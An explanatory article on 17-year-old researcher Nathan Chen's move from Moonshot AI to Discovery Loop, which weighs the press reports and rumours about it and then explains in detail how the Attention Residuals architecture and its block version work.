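# Nathan Chen's move from Moonshot AI to Discovery Loop

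## The departure, the report and the confirmation

Nathan Chen Guangyu, a 17-year-old machine-learning researcher from Shenzhen, works at Discovery Loop, an American start-up that aims to automate research with AI. On 15 October 2026, he announced that he was no longer at Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models. The press first linked him to the wrong employer and later, relying on an anonymous account, to Discovery Loop. He confirmed the job in a social media post on 3 December.

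Chen became known outside his field in March 2026. In *Meet 17-year-old Nathan Chen, co-author of Kimi's 'impressive' work*, Li (2026) described him as a 12th-grader and the first-listed author of a new Moonshot paper, which Elon Musk had praised on X. Moonshot drew wide notice in July with its Kimi K3 model. Fortune (2026) described K3 as apparently catching up with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind Claude and ChatGPT.

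Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026, after K3's release, with three longtime Google colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. In a launch thread that the investor Radical Ventures republished, Dean described the company as a public benefit corporation, a type of US company that commits to a stated public purpose as well as to profit. Its mission is to automate machine learning, science and engineering.

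### The farewell post and the Anthropic rumour

In his post of 15 October, Chen wrote that he had recently left Moonshot. He called the past year the best time of his life so far, thanked the team for taking a chance on a 16-year-old and ended by saying there was more to explore. DoNews' *Kimi少了一个天才少年* (2026), a column written the next day, noted that Chen gave no reason for leaving and did not name his next employer.

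The guessing started in the replies. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic on scaling up reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outcomes), congratulated Chen, asked whether he still planned to study at Carnegie Mellon University, and then invited him to San Francisco. Chen thanked him and said he was heading to the Bay Area.

At about ten o'clock the same evening, Beijing time, *月暗之面天才少年陈广宇刚离职，就被Anthropic挖角* (杨, 2026) reported on the Chinese technology site DoNews that Anthropic had already poached Chen. The summary attached to the page said he would travel to the Bay Area to join the company. The body of the article contains Douglas's invitation and Chen's friendly reply, but no statement from Chen, Anthropic or anyone else that he had accepted a job there. The headline was an inference from that public exchange.

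*17岁天才少年，离职了* (2026), an article in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), then recorded a more specific version of the rumour, that Chen would join Anthropic's Claude team and work on scalable reinforcement learning. This is also Douglas's specialty. People most likely copied the detail from his job, but there is too little evidence to be confident.

Chen ended the speculation about Anthropic on 16 October, when someone asked whether he was going there and he said no. His answer was the only statement about his next employer in that first week from someone who certainly knew, and it ruled out only Anthropic.

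Part of the confusion came from two names in Douglas's invitation. According to the DoNews column, Douglas suggested that Chen come to San Francisco and work with teams such as "Prime" and "Base10". The magazine 中国新闻周刊 took both for teams inside Anthropic, but it was probably wrong about "Prime". VnExpress' *Thần đồng AI 17 tuổi bất ngờ rời công ty Trung Quốc* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper article that drew on the *South China Morning Post*, listed Prime Intellect, a separate AI company, among the firms that congratulated Chen and invited him to the Bay Area. "Prime" is a natural short form of that name. "Base10" may be Baseten, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other firms and whose name sounds the same, but none of the reports identifies it as Baseten.

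If both names belong to other companies, Douglas was recommending a city and its start-ups at least as much as his own employer. But VnExpress, citing the broadcaster SBS, also wrote that he had suggested Chen join Anthropic. On either reading, he made a public invitation, which falls well short of a signed contract.

### The anonymous account

On 20 October, Arfur Grok, an anonymous account that tracks the movements of AI researchers in Silicon Valley, posted that Chen was going to Discovery Loop. The reports that repeated the claim offered no document or named witness, only the account's record. According to VnExpress' *Thần đồng AI Trung Quốc 'đã gia nhập' startup* (2026), the news site Axios credited Arfur Grok with correctly reporting Luke Metz's move from OpenAI to Meta in August and Andrew Tulloch's from Meta to Anthropic in September.

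The claim was plausible but unproven. Two correct reports are some evidence that the owner hears from informed people, but weak evidence of how often the owner is right, since nobody published a count of the wrong ones.

The *South China Morning Post* then asked Chen and Discovery Loop about the hire. Chen did not comment, and a representative of Discovery Loop declined to discuss personnel matters. Companies give that answer to both true and false rumours, so it is weak evidence either way. Chen's silence is slightly stronger evidence that the rumour was true, because he had been willing to deny the Anthropic story four days earlier. But he may have tired of answering such questions, so outsiders had no good reason in October to treat the hire as a fact.

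Several outlets did so anyway, and some stated the claim more firmly. Bianews' *离职Kimi后，陈广宇被曝加入美国AI初创公司* (2026) attributed the news to Arfur Grok and wrote that Chen planned to join. 快科技's *17岁天才少年被曝加入美国AI初创公司* (2026), from the same day, cited only unnamed "reports" and wrote that he had already joined. VnExpress used both versions in one article, with "has joined" in quotation marks in the headline and "will join" in the text. New information doesn't explain the difference, because the firmest version appeared about three hours before the Bianews article. A reader who saw all of these might have counted several confirmations, but the only identifiable source was one anonymous post.

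### Chen's own post

Six weeks then passed without confirmation. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) wrote to Chen after the October leak and got no reply, according to its later article *Kimi“天才少年”去向确认* (2026). On 2 December Dean announced that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion. The next day Chen posted that he had joined the company. He wrote that he enjoyed working with his colleagues, and that being part of a start-up so early was fun and more challenging than he had expected.

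The post also hints at when Chen started. He shared Dean's funding announcement and quoted a passage from it about how much a small, close team can get done. According to 钛媒体's *人均价值2800万美元，17岁陈广宇加入一场豪赌*, a commentary from a few days later, he added that the passage came close to how he had felt when he first joined. He was looking back on joining, so he had probably been at Discovery Loop for some time by 3 December, though no source gives a starting date. Arfur Grok named the right employer, but it is impossible to tell whether "has joined" was already true on 21 October or whether the outlets that printed it were early.

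None of the coverage quotes Discovery Loop on the hire, and Dean's post of 2 December does not mention Chen by name. The confirmation comes from Chen's own statement and his X profile, which by then gave his location as Palo Alto and included the company's handle. This is enough evidence because Chen is a primary source on where he works, he made the claim under his own name while quoting his employer's chief executive, and Discovery Loop could easily have corrected him. Later articles, such as Bianews' *17岁Kimi天才少年，官宣加入Jeff Dean新公司* (2026) and 快科技's *17岁Kimi天才少年转投新东家* (2026), repeat his announcement without adding independent evidence.

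Chen has not disclosed his title, his pay or the problem he is working on. 观察者网 suggested that his experience would suit the company because research on model design and fast code has clear numerical measures of success, which an automated system needs to judge its own experiments. This is a sensible reading, but neither Chen nor Dean has described the job in those terms.

### The reasons he gave

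Chen has never publicly explained why he left Moonshot. In his farewell post he mentioned having more to explore, which is consistent with almost any reason.

Yulun Du, a Moonshot researcher who wrote the March paper with Chen, came closest to explaining the departure. Du wrote that the two of them had talked at length about the decision several times. He found it sad and heartbreaking to see Chen go, but thought that exploring widely and following new curiosities might be best for someone of Chen's age. Du was in a position to know Chen's reasons, but he published his own view of what would be good for Chen, in a public goodbye to a friend, where few people would air a grievance.

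Another statement that often appears beside these is about Chen's unfinished degree at Carnegie Mellon. Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, recounted asking Chen why he was not finishing it. As 杨 relayed it, Chen replied that San Francisco had a different atmosphere and that everyone there wanted to do the same things he did. He may also have preferred San Francisco to Beijing for this reason, but he did not say so, at least in Das's account.

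Chen's LinkedIn profile listed him as a student at Carnegie Mellon from August to September 2026, so he may have stopped working at Moonshot well before he announced his departure. The reports give the date of the announcement but not of his last working day.

Other possible motives remain guesswork. Reports of large job offers were circulating by then, and money may have mattered. Moonshot was also preparing to go public in Hong Kong, which VnExpress gave as one reason the timing surprised people in the industry. Employees who hold shares often have a reason to stay until a company goes public. There is no public information on whether Chen held any shares, whether Moonshot tried to keep him, or whether he disagreed with its direction. He praised his former colleagues in his farewell post and gave no sign of a quarrel, but people seldom mention quarrels in such posts.

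### Basic terms

Chen's work at Moonshot dealt with the internal design of large language models and the cost of training and running them. A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next *token*, which may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

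The function contains a huge number of adjustable values, called *parameters* or weights, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single graphics processor can hold, so a model of this size has to run on many processors at once. When a company releases a model with *open weights*, anyone can download the parameters and run or modify the model, but the company doesn't have to publish the data or code used to train it.

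The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a long series of processing steps called *layers*. The DoNews column compares them to people working on a problem in relay, each handing a result to the next. Feed-forward layers, which transform each token's vector separately, alternate with attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens. Many authors count such a pair as one layer, but here they count as two.

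*Attention* is a weighted average of stored vectors, with weights that depend on what the vectors contain. The model first gives every stored vector $v_i$ a score $s_i$ for its relevance to the current step. In the standard version it then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and averages:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

With three vectors and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first vector contributes most to the average and the other two contribute less. The vectors don't have to belong to different tokens. The method in Chen's best-known paper averages the outputs of different layers in the same way.

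Language models are trained to reduce a measure of error called the *loss*. The model reads a real text and predicts each next token, and the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69; at one quarter, it is 1.39.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. More compute generally lowers the loss, with diminishing returns, so researchers can measure the benefit of a better design by how much extra compute the old design would need to reach the same loss.

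The rule needs an adjustment for a *mixture of experts*, a design that replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts. A small selector picks a few of them for each token. All the experts take up memory, but only the selected ones do any calculation, so $N$ in the formula should count only the parameters that a token uses. A model can therefore have trillions of parameters without a proportional increase in the computation for each token.

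How long a computation takes depends on more than the number of operations. A graphics processor, or GPU, does thousands of calculations in parallel. A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Two kernels can compute the same result at very different speeds, often because one moves less data between the processor's memory and the units that do the arithmetic.

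## How Chen learned the field and what he contributed

Chen was still in high school when he began his first research internship, about fifteen months after he started reading about AI. Most public information about those months comes from Chinese news sites' retellings of his personal blog and his posts on X.

### From reading papers to a research job

According to 爱范儿's *17岁Kimi天才少年离职，否认加入Anthropic，被曝手握5份千万offer* (2026), Chen wrote on his blog that in 2024, in his first year of high school, he grew tired of collecting activities for university applications and decided to spend the time on things that interested him. The DoNews column dates this decision to April. He had no clear direction at first. He read about AI safety, physics and the lives of people in technology, and tried a decision tree (a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions) on data he had collected himself.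 To understand more complex models, he uploaded research papers to Google's AI model Gemini, which he half-jokingly called "sensei Gemini", and kept asking about whatever he didn't follow.

In February 2025 Chen took part in a hackathon for secondary school students, with an idea for a mechanical helping hand called ThirdArm, and met some experienced people from the technology industry. According to 观察者网, one of the judges, Dong Kehan, inspired him to take up large models. 杨 reported that Moonshot AI hosted the event, but this may confuse the company with Moonshot Academy (探月学校), a separate school in Beijing. The school's founder, Wang Xiqiao, organises student hackathons, according to 中国新闻周刊. If Moonshot AI did host the event, it might have noticed Chen nine months before it hired him.

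Chen had help besides Gemini, which the common story of a boy who taught himself with a chatbot leaves out. Li wrote that Yuan Jingyang, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, guided him through the classic papers, and that he also followed open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

In May 2025, when Chen had about 20 followers, he published a blog post about DeltaNet, a form of attention that keeps a memory of fixed size and corrects it as each new token arrives. Songlin Yang, one of DeltaNet's main developers and then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to him, and other researchers began to notice the post. They included the chief executive of Tilde Research, a small American AI start-up, who arranged a call to tell him about the company's projects.

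Chen's blog post got him a conversation, but he didn't join Tilde straight away. According to the DoNews column, he kept reading papers and writing code, and applied only once he could write his own GPU kernels and use them in training. Li adds that he had to pass a timed test. In July he went to Palo Alto for seven weeks and worked with Tilde's researchers on MoMoE, a version of mixture of experts that needs less memory. He later recalled spending 15 hours a day in the office.

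Moonshot made him an offer after that summer, and he joined in November 2025, during his last year of high school. In his farewell post he thanked Yulun Du in particular for hiring him. One of his first tasks was to speed up the kernels for Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's attention method with a fixed-size memory. By January 2026 he was posting about a change to model design that he was working on with his colleague Yu Zhang. The Attention Residuals paper came out two months later.

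Chen spent very little time at Carnegie Mellon, as the dates on his LinkedIn profile show. Deedy Das also posted about an unnamed 17-year-old who left a leading American university after two weeks. Both 杨 and 爱范儿 identified the student as Chen, and the details fit him closely.

### Where the accounts conflict

The reports give different dates for when Chen began machine learning. According to 杨, he began exploring it in depth in 2024. 观察者网 puts his first contact with large models after the February 2025 hackathon, and 中国新闻周刊 gives both 2024 and March 2025 in the same article. The account in 爱范儿, which follows Chen's blog most closely, reconciles most of these dates. It describes him reading widely and trying simple models in 2024, then studying the subject more systematically from March 2025. He had therefore studied systematically for about eight months when he joined Moonshot, or had been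 learning for about nineteen months if one counts from April 2024. Articles that stress how fast he learned tend to use the later date.

Accounts of his programming background differ too. 杨 wrote that he had a solid background in competitive programming. The DoNews column, which appeared on the same website four days later, says he started with no olympiad gold medal and no childhood experience of coding. Both could be true, since a student can start late, enter contests and not win a gold medal, but neither article names a source for its claim, so it is hard to choose between them. He could certainly program well by the summer of 2025, because writing a GPU kernel good enough for training takes real skill, but it is unclear when he learned.

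Reports also differ on his position at Moonshot. Li, who wrote while Chen still worked there, and the DoNews column both say he joined as an intern. 杨 called him a machine learning researcher, as did the newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *17岁天才少年被“争抢”，美国AI大牛也发出邀请，本人回应* (2026). The best evidence for the second title is 清华大学姚班研讨会's *Seminar #89* (2026), which announced a talk that Chen and Zhang gave at Tsinghua University in April. Its speaker note describes the two as researchers in Moonshot's Scaling Team. Speakers usually supply such notes themselves, so Chen or Zhang probably wrote the description.

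He may have started as an intern and changed status later, or he may have worked as a researcher on an intern's contract throughout. An internship would be normal for someone still at school. Either way, the title is a poor guide to his work there.

### The author list

*Attention Residuals* (2026) has 36 authors. Chen is listed first, as Guangyu Chen, followed by Yu Zhang and Jianlin Su, who were both already well known in the field. Zhang is the first author of Kimi Linear, the Moonshot paper that introduced KDA, and Su proposed rotary position embedding, a widely used way to give a model information about word order.

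According to the note on contributions in *Attention Residuals*, the paper lists its authors in order of the significance of their contributions, except that the project's leaders come last. Asterisks mark the contributions of Chen, Zhang and Su as equal.

The asterisks mark Chen, Zhang and Su as equal contributors, so Chen's place at the head of the list doesn't mean he contributed most, as the ordering rule alone would suggest. The note doesn't cover how the three settled their order. It isn't alphabetical, since Zhang comes before Su, and it doesn't put the originator of the idea first, since that was Su. It is accurate to call Chen a "co-first author", but the note doesn't support calling him the "lead author".

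The author list is decent evidence that Chen's colleagues saw him as one of the three main contributors, at least outside the leadership. They knew the work, and anyone placed too low had a reason to object. Su and Zhang also had something to lose by letting a colleague who had joined four months earlier be listed first. Nothing in the record suggests that publicity decided the order, though Moonshot may have liked the attention a 17-year-old first author would bring.

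An author list doesn't show how much each person contributed. The same list would fit a project in which Chen, Zhang and Su each did 30% of the work and the other 33 people shared the remaining 10%, or one in which the three did 4% each and everyone else did a little less. The leaders, who include Moonshot's co-founders Zhilin Yang, Yuxin Wu and Xinyu Zhou, are listed at the end, but their position doesn't show their share either. The note doesn't divide the work into tasks, so it doesn't show which part was Chen's.

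### What Chen did on the paper

The best source on Chen's contribution is a co-author, Su (2026), who gave his own history of the project in *Attention Residuals Memoirs* three days after the paper came out. He writes that he had the idea of replacing the plain running sum of layer outputs with a weighted average. He chose a very simple formula for the weights so that he could try something quickly, and it worked surprisingly well. When he showed the early results to his group, Zhang and "Nathan" became interested and joined him to test the method on larger models. Together they tried more complicated designs, most of which did worse than the simple one, and kept one small addition that gave steady gains.

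The project then nearly stalled. One engineer worked out that the method would be practical for running a finished model, but the engineers responsible for training concluded that it wasn't quite feasible on Moonshot's existing systems. Each layer needed the outputs of all the earlier ones, which meant storing more data and moving it between processors. Su summed up the problem as "we are poor". The team first limited each layer to a window of earlier outputs, but this did worse than ordinary residual connections. Zhang and Chen then proposed Block AttnRes, which adds up the outputs within groups of layers and averages over the sums. It kept most of the benefit with little overhead, and both the training and the inference engineers accepted it.

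One can credit Chen and Zhang jointly, with some confidence, for testing the method at larger scale and proposing the block version. Su had an obvious interest in recording that the first idea was his, but none in crediting others with the design that made it usable. He may have been generous to a young colleague who was already in the news, but he also named Zhang, and he wrote for specialists when everyone involved could correct him. How Zhang and Chen divided the work is not public.

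By Su's account, Moonshot could not have used Attention Residuals in its large models without the block design, or something like it, to reduce the overhead. But the design was needed only because Su had found a method worth making efficient, and it reached Moonshot's models only because the engineers checked the overhead and built the systems to support it. It therefore makes little sense to credit Attention Residuals to one inventor.

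### His part in Kimi K3

每日经济新闻 correctly wrote that Chen had contributed to both of K3's core designs, AttnRes and KDA, though KDA already existed when he joined, a month after the Kimi Linear paper appeared in October 2025. In his farewell post, he described optimising KDA's GPU kernels with Zhang and trying out possible designs. He also mentioned research on optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and helping to prepare the demonstrations for K3's launch.

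The post is a first-hand source, and the colleagues he thanked in it could have disputed anything false. But it lists his activities without showing how important they were. A contributor list for a model the size of K3 would not show this either, since it can confirm that someone took part but not how much of the result depended on them. 杨, a journalist, judged Chen to be one of Kimi's core developers. That is reasonable for AttnRes, but there is much less public evidence for it elsewhere in the model.

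### The reaction in March 2026

The paper became famous within a day. Musk wrote "Impressive work from Kimi" on X. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joked that people had apparently not taken "Attention Is All You Need" literally enough. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017. The Transformer used attention to connect tokens but kept the plain addition between layers that AttnRes replaces. 环球网 (2026) reported that Jerry Tworek, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, called the work "deep learning 2.0".

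These comments show that well-informed people found the idea interesting. They are weak evidence that it works, because nobody outside Moonshot could have trained a large model with it in the hours between the paper's release and the first praise. 每日经济新闻 also exaggerated Karpathy's joke, turning it into a statement that the research truly put the idea of the 2017 paper into practice. None of the three quoted remarks mentions Chen. Musk praised Kimi, and the press connected the compliment to Chen, the youngest person named on the paper.

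Some specialists were less impressed by the novelty, and after the release readers pointed out several related papers that the team had failed to cite. Su apologised and explained that the team had begun searching the literature only when preparing the report, after nearly all the tests had succeeded. The team was startled by how much it found. *Attention Residuals* discusses several earlier methods that give layers direct access to older outputs, including DenseNet, DenseFormer and MUDDFormer. Su agreed that attention across layers was no longer a new idea in 2026, but said that, to his team's knowledge, nobody had previously made it a strong replacement for residual connections in a sufficiently large model while keeping training and inference efficient.

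If he is right, the complaint about novelty reduces Su's share of the credit more than Chen's. The general idea had predecessors, so the paper's value lies largely in making it work at scale, which Chen and Zhang helped to do. By the same argument, the engineers further down the list, whom the press hardly mentioned, also deserve more credit.

In interviews after the paper came out, Chen repeatedly asked people not to "make gods" but to look at what the team had done together and the problem it was trying to solve. According to 杨, he also said that members of the Kimi team had all contributed to the paper and that he hoped attention would not go only to individuals. His remarks agree with Su's account of how the work got done, though they could pass for ordinary modesty.

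## How Attention Residuals work

Attention Residuals (AttnRes) replaces the residual connection, the plain addition that links a model's layers, and leaves the layers unchanged. The residual connection comes from a 2015 paper on image recognition, and almost every large language model still uses it.

### Plain addition and its problems

Let $h_l$ be the vector that enters layer $l$ for one token, and let $f_l$ be the calculation that the layer performs. The first vector, $h_1$, is the token's *embedding*, its vector before any layer has processed it. With a residual connection, the model adds each layer's output to that layer's input:

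$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_{l-1}(h_{l-1})$$

The same rule defines $h_{l-1}$ in terms of $h_{l-2}$, and so on down to the embedding. Substituting repeatedly gives:

$$h_l = h_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{l-1} f_i(h_i)$$

Layer 50 therefore reads the embedding plus the outputs of layers 1 to 49, each with a weight of exactly 1.

Researchers adopted the addition because it makes deep networks trainable. Training works backwards from the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and calculates how a small change in each vector would affect it. For a model with $L$ layers, that calculation is a product with one factor per layer:

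$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L} \prod_{j=l}^{L-1}\left(I + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial h_j}\right)$$

The identity matrix $I$ in each factor comes from the addition. It lets part of the training signal reach the early layers unchanged. Without it, a signal that shrank by 10% at every layer would fall to about 0.003% of its original strength after 100 layers.

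*Attention Residuals* traces three problems to the fixed weights. One is that no layer can select which earlier outputs to use. An attention layer and a feed-forward layer do different work and may need different mixtures of those outputs, but both get the plain sum.

The addition can also destroy information. Suppose the embedding is (12, 0, 0), layer 1 outputs (0, 12, 0) and layer 2 outputs (0, −12, 12). Layer 3 then receives the sum, (12, 0, 12). The middle numbers have cancelled, so the sum contains no trace of layer 1's output. The loss is rarely this complete in real models, because their vectors have thousands of entries and a trained model can keep many outputs apart by writing them in different directions. But a deep model adds a hundred or more outputs into the same vector, and a later layer may not be able to separate them.

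The remaining problem is that outputs have to grow with depth. Most current models normalise a copy of the running sum before each layer processes it, usually with an operation called RMSNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, it divides by the root mean square of the entries:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

Each layer therefore gets an input of the same size, while the running sum keeps growing. If the sum has reached size 99, an output of size 1 changes it by about 1%. A late layer can have more effect only by producing a larger output, which makes the sum larger for the layers after it and can make training unstable. The paper connects this dilution to earlier experiments in which researchers removed a significant fraction of a model's layers with little harm. Those experiments fit the explanation but don't prove it, since the layers could be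 redundant for other reasons.

Highway networks, another design from 2015, use learned weights to blend the running vector with the newest output. Even with these weights, each layer receives a single vector that mixes everything before it, so it can't pick out the output of, say, layer 7.

### Attention across layers

Language models once had a similar difficulty with text. Recurrent neural networks, the main design before the Transformer, process tokens one at a time, updating a single state at each step. By the end of a long passage, that state has to summarise the whole passage. Attention removed this bottleneck by giving each token direct access to all the earlier ones.

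In *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (2026), Kimbo Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, use equations to show the parallel between recurrent networks and residual connections. A recurrent network updates its state by $h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, x_{t+1})$, where $t$ counts tokens and $x_{t+1}$ is the next one. The residual rule has almost the same form, with layers in place of tokens. AttnRes takes attention, the remedy that had already worked across the tokens of a text, and applies it across layers.

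The computation in standard attention grows with the square of the number of items, which makes a text of a million tokens demanding to process. Models have fewer than a thousand layers, so using attention to compare every layer with every earlier one is practical.

AttnRes keeps the earlier outputs separate. Call the embedding $v_0$ and the output of layer $i$ $v_i$. Each layer $l$ has a learned vector $w_l$, its *query*, and the model calculates the layer's input in three steps:

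$$s_{i \to l} = w_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)$$

$$\alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{e^{s_{i \to l}}}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} e^{s_{j \to l}}}$$

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i$$

The model normalises each earlier output to get a *key*. It multiplies the key by the query, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score. As in standard attention, the *softmax* formula then turns the scores into weights. The layer's input is the weighted average of the original outputs.

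A layer's query is the same for every token once training ends, but the keys come from the outputs for the current token, so the weights still vary with the text. The calculation never mixes information between tokens, which the ordinary attention layers still do.

The three vectors from the earlier example show the effect. Let layer 3 have the query (0, 0, 0.566). The embedding and the output of layer 1 both score 0, because their last entries are 0. The key for layer 2 is about (0, −1.22, 1.22), so its score is 0.693, which is ln 2. The exponentials are 1, 1 and 2, and they add up to 4, so the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Layer 3 now reads:

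$$\tfrac{1}{4}(12, 0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0, 12, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0, -12, 12) = (3, -3, 6)$$

The middle numbers no longer cancel. A later layer with a different query could give layer 1 most of the weight and recover its output almost intact.

The rule also removes the need for later layers to produce larger outputs. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest vector in it, so a layer's input doesn't grow with depth as a sum does. A late layer can have a strong influence by receiving a high weight.

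### The starting point and the keys

Moonshot's researchers set every query to zero at the start of training. All the scores are then 0, so in the example each weight is 1/3. Layer 3 receives (4, 0, 4), which is the ordinary sum (12, 0, 12) divided by three.

Dividing by three makes no difference to a layer that normalises its input because, as Su points out, RMSNorm gives the same result for $x$ and for any positive multiple of $x$. Averaging therefore has the same effect as summing, so a new AttnRes model initially behaves like an ordinary residual network and changes gradually during training. Random queries would instead give some layers more weight before any of them had learned anything useful. In Moonshot's tests, starting the queries at zero prevented unstable training.

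The first training step can move the queries away from zero because, even when the weights are equal, giving slightly more weight to one source would usually change the loss.

Normalising the keys prevents outputs from getting larger weights merely because they are large. Without it, doubling an output would double its score. A score of 2 would become 4, and its exponential would rise from about 7.4 to 54.6. With RMSNorm, the score depends on an output's direction, not its size. The averaged vectors keep their original sizes, however, so a large output still contributes more than a small one with the same weight.

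*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how engineers at the Russian technology company Yandex used the method in their own model. Their version of RMSNorm multiplies each entry by a learned scale after the division, which can bring back some differences in key size. They kept the scale because it improved results, so preventing extreme differences in key size may matter more than making all keys exactly the same size.

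A later paper, *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), criticizes AttnRes for using the same output as both key and value, which it calls "address-content coupling". In ordinary attention, the model calculates keys and values with separate learned matrices, so one part of a vector can determine its relevance while another part supplies its content. In AttnRes, an output may have to contain both the features that match the right queries and the information that later layers need.

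The method adds few parameters because each layer gains only one query and one RMSNorm. A model with 128 layers and vectors of 7,168 entries would gain fewer than two million parameters, while the largest models have trillions. The Moonshot team also tried calculating the query from the current token, which lowered the loss a little further but required a large extra matrix in every layer. This approach would also have made the finished model slower, because the model can do a query's work in advance only if the query is fixed.

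### The cost of keeping every output

In *full AttnRes*, the form described so far, each layer can read every earlier output. A 128-layer model has 8,256 pairs of a layer and a source. Scoring and averaging them takes about 240 million operations per token when the vectors have 7,168 entries. Multiplying a vector by two or three square matrices of that width takes roughly as many operations, and a large model does far more such multiplications for every token.

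The arithmetic adds little overhead compared with storing and moving the outputs. In a small training run, storing them takes no extra memory, because training already has to keep every layer's output to work backwards from the loss.

Large training runs usually save memory by *recomputation*, which means discarding most intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. Full AttnRes interferes with this because every later layer may still need the discarded outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that ordinary residuals require saving only one vector per token for each pair of attention and feed-forward layers, while a straightforward version of full AttnRes requires three because it also keeps both layers' outputs. Yandex's engineers reduced this to two by moving the points where the system saves results, so that one vector could serve two purposes.

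Large runs also split the model across many processors. In *pipeline parallelism*, each group of processors, called a stage, holds several consecutive layers and passes its results to the next stage. With ordinary residuals, a stage passes on one vector per token, because the running sum contains everything the next stage needs. With full AttnRes, a stage that ends after layer 64 has to pass on 65 vectors per token, the embedding and the 64 layer outputs.

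*Depth Memory* (2026) explains that full AttnRes also creates a storage problem during inference (running a trained model), because it has to retain earlier outputs that an ordinary model could discard as it runs.

### Block AttnRes

The block version that Zhang and Chen proposed combines the two rules. It uses plain addition over short distances and attention over long ones. The designer divides the $L$ layers into $N$ blocks of $S$ layers each. Within block $n$, the model adds the outputs together as usual:

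$$b_n = \sum_{j \in \text{block } n} f_j(h_j)$$

The embedding counts as a block of its own, $b_0$. Each layer scores and averages block sums instead of individual layer outputs, using the same query, RMSNorm and softmax as before. It uses the embedding, all the completed blocks, and the *partial sum* of the outputs of earlier layers in its own block. The first layer of a block has no partial sum, so it uses only the embedding and the completed blocks. After the last layer, the model takes one more weighted average over the blocks to produce its final vector.

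With 128 layers and 8 blocks, each block has 16 layers. Layer 37 is the fifth layer of the third block. It reads four vectors:

- the embedding, $b_0$
- the sum of layers 1 to 16, $b_1$
- the sum of layers 17 to 32, $b_2$
- the partial sum of layers 33 to 36

The model adds layer 37's output to the partial sum, and layer 38 reads the updated sum. After layer 48, the partial sum becomes $b_3$ and the next block begins. Under full AttnRes, layer 37 would attend to 37 vectors. In the block version, even layer 128 has only nine sources: the embedding, seven completed blocks and one partial sum.

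Starting the queries at zero is still safe, because the embedding, the completed blocks and the partial sum add up to the ordinary running sum, and their equal-weight average is that sum divided by the number of sources. Normalising the keys matters more here than in the full version, because a sum of 16 outputs can be much larger than a partial sum containing only one.

Grouping layers into blocks makes selection coarser. Layer 37 can give more weight to layers 17 to 32 as a group, but not to layer 20 alone. Outputs can still cancel within a block, and sums still grow until the block ends.

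The method is full AttnRes when there are as many blocks as layers, and close to an ordinary residual connection when there is only one block, except that the embedding stays separate. Moonshot's researchers settled on about eight blocks, which kept most of the improvement in their tests. Yandex's engineers instead fixed the block size at eight layers.

Blocks also solve the recomputation problem. The partial sum can serve as the saved vector for each pair of layers, and at the end of a block it becomes the block sum without another copy. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, this brings saved memory back to one vector per pair, as with ordinary residuals.

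### Training across many processors

Block AttnRes reduces the number of vectors that have to travel between pipeline stages, but a simple implementation still sends some of them repeatedly because of a common way of scheduling the work. Engineers often give each group of processors several separate pieces of the model instead of one long piece, so that the groups spend less time waiting. With four groups and eight pieces, group 1 holds pieces 1 and 5, group 2 holds pieces 2 and 6, and so on. A token's data therefore passes through all four groups twice.

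If each piece completes one block and every transfer includes all the completed blocks, the seven transfers carry 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 vectors per token, or 28 in total, not counting the embedding. But when the data returns to group 1 for piece 5, that group already has the block it calculated during piece 1. The other groups also have the blocks they received or calculated earlier.

Moonshot's *cross-stage caching* keeps those blocks in each group's local memory and sends only the missing ones. The first three transfers still carry 1, 2 and 3 vectors. Each of the remaining four carries 4, for a total of 22. With $P$ groups, $V$ pieces per group and $C = PV$ pieces in all, the two totals are:

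$$\text{without caching: } \frac{C(C-1)}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{with caching: } \frac{P(P-1)}{2} + (V-1)P^2$$

The total falls by only about a fifth in this example, but the largest single transfer falls from seven vectors to four. Shrinking the largest transfer helps because processors can send data while they calculate, and a transfer that finishes before the calculation does adds almost no time.

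*Attention Residuals* reports that Block AttnRes added less than 4% to training time with pipeline parallelism, and a negligible amount without it. Moonshot took these measurements on its own systems, and the increase could be larger for a team with slower connections between processors.

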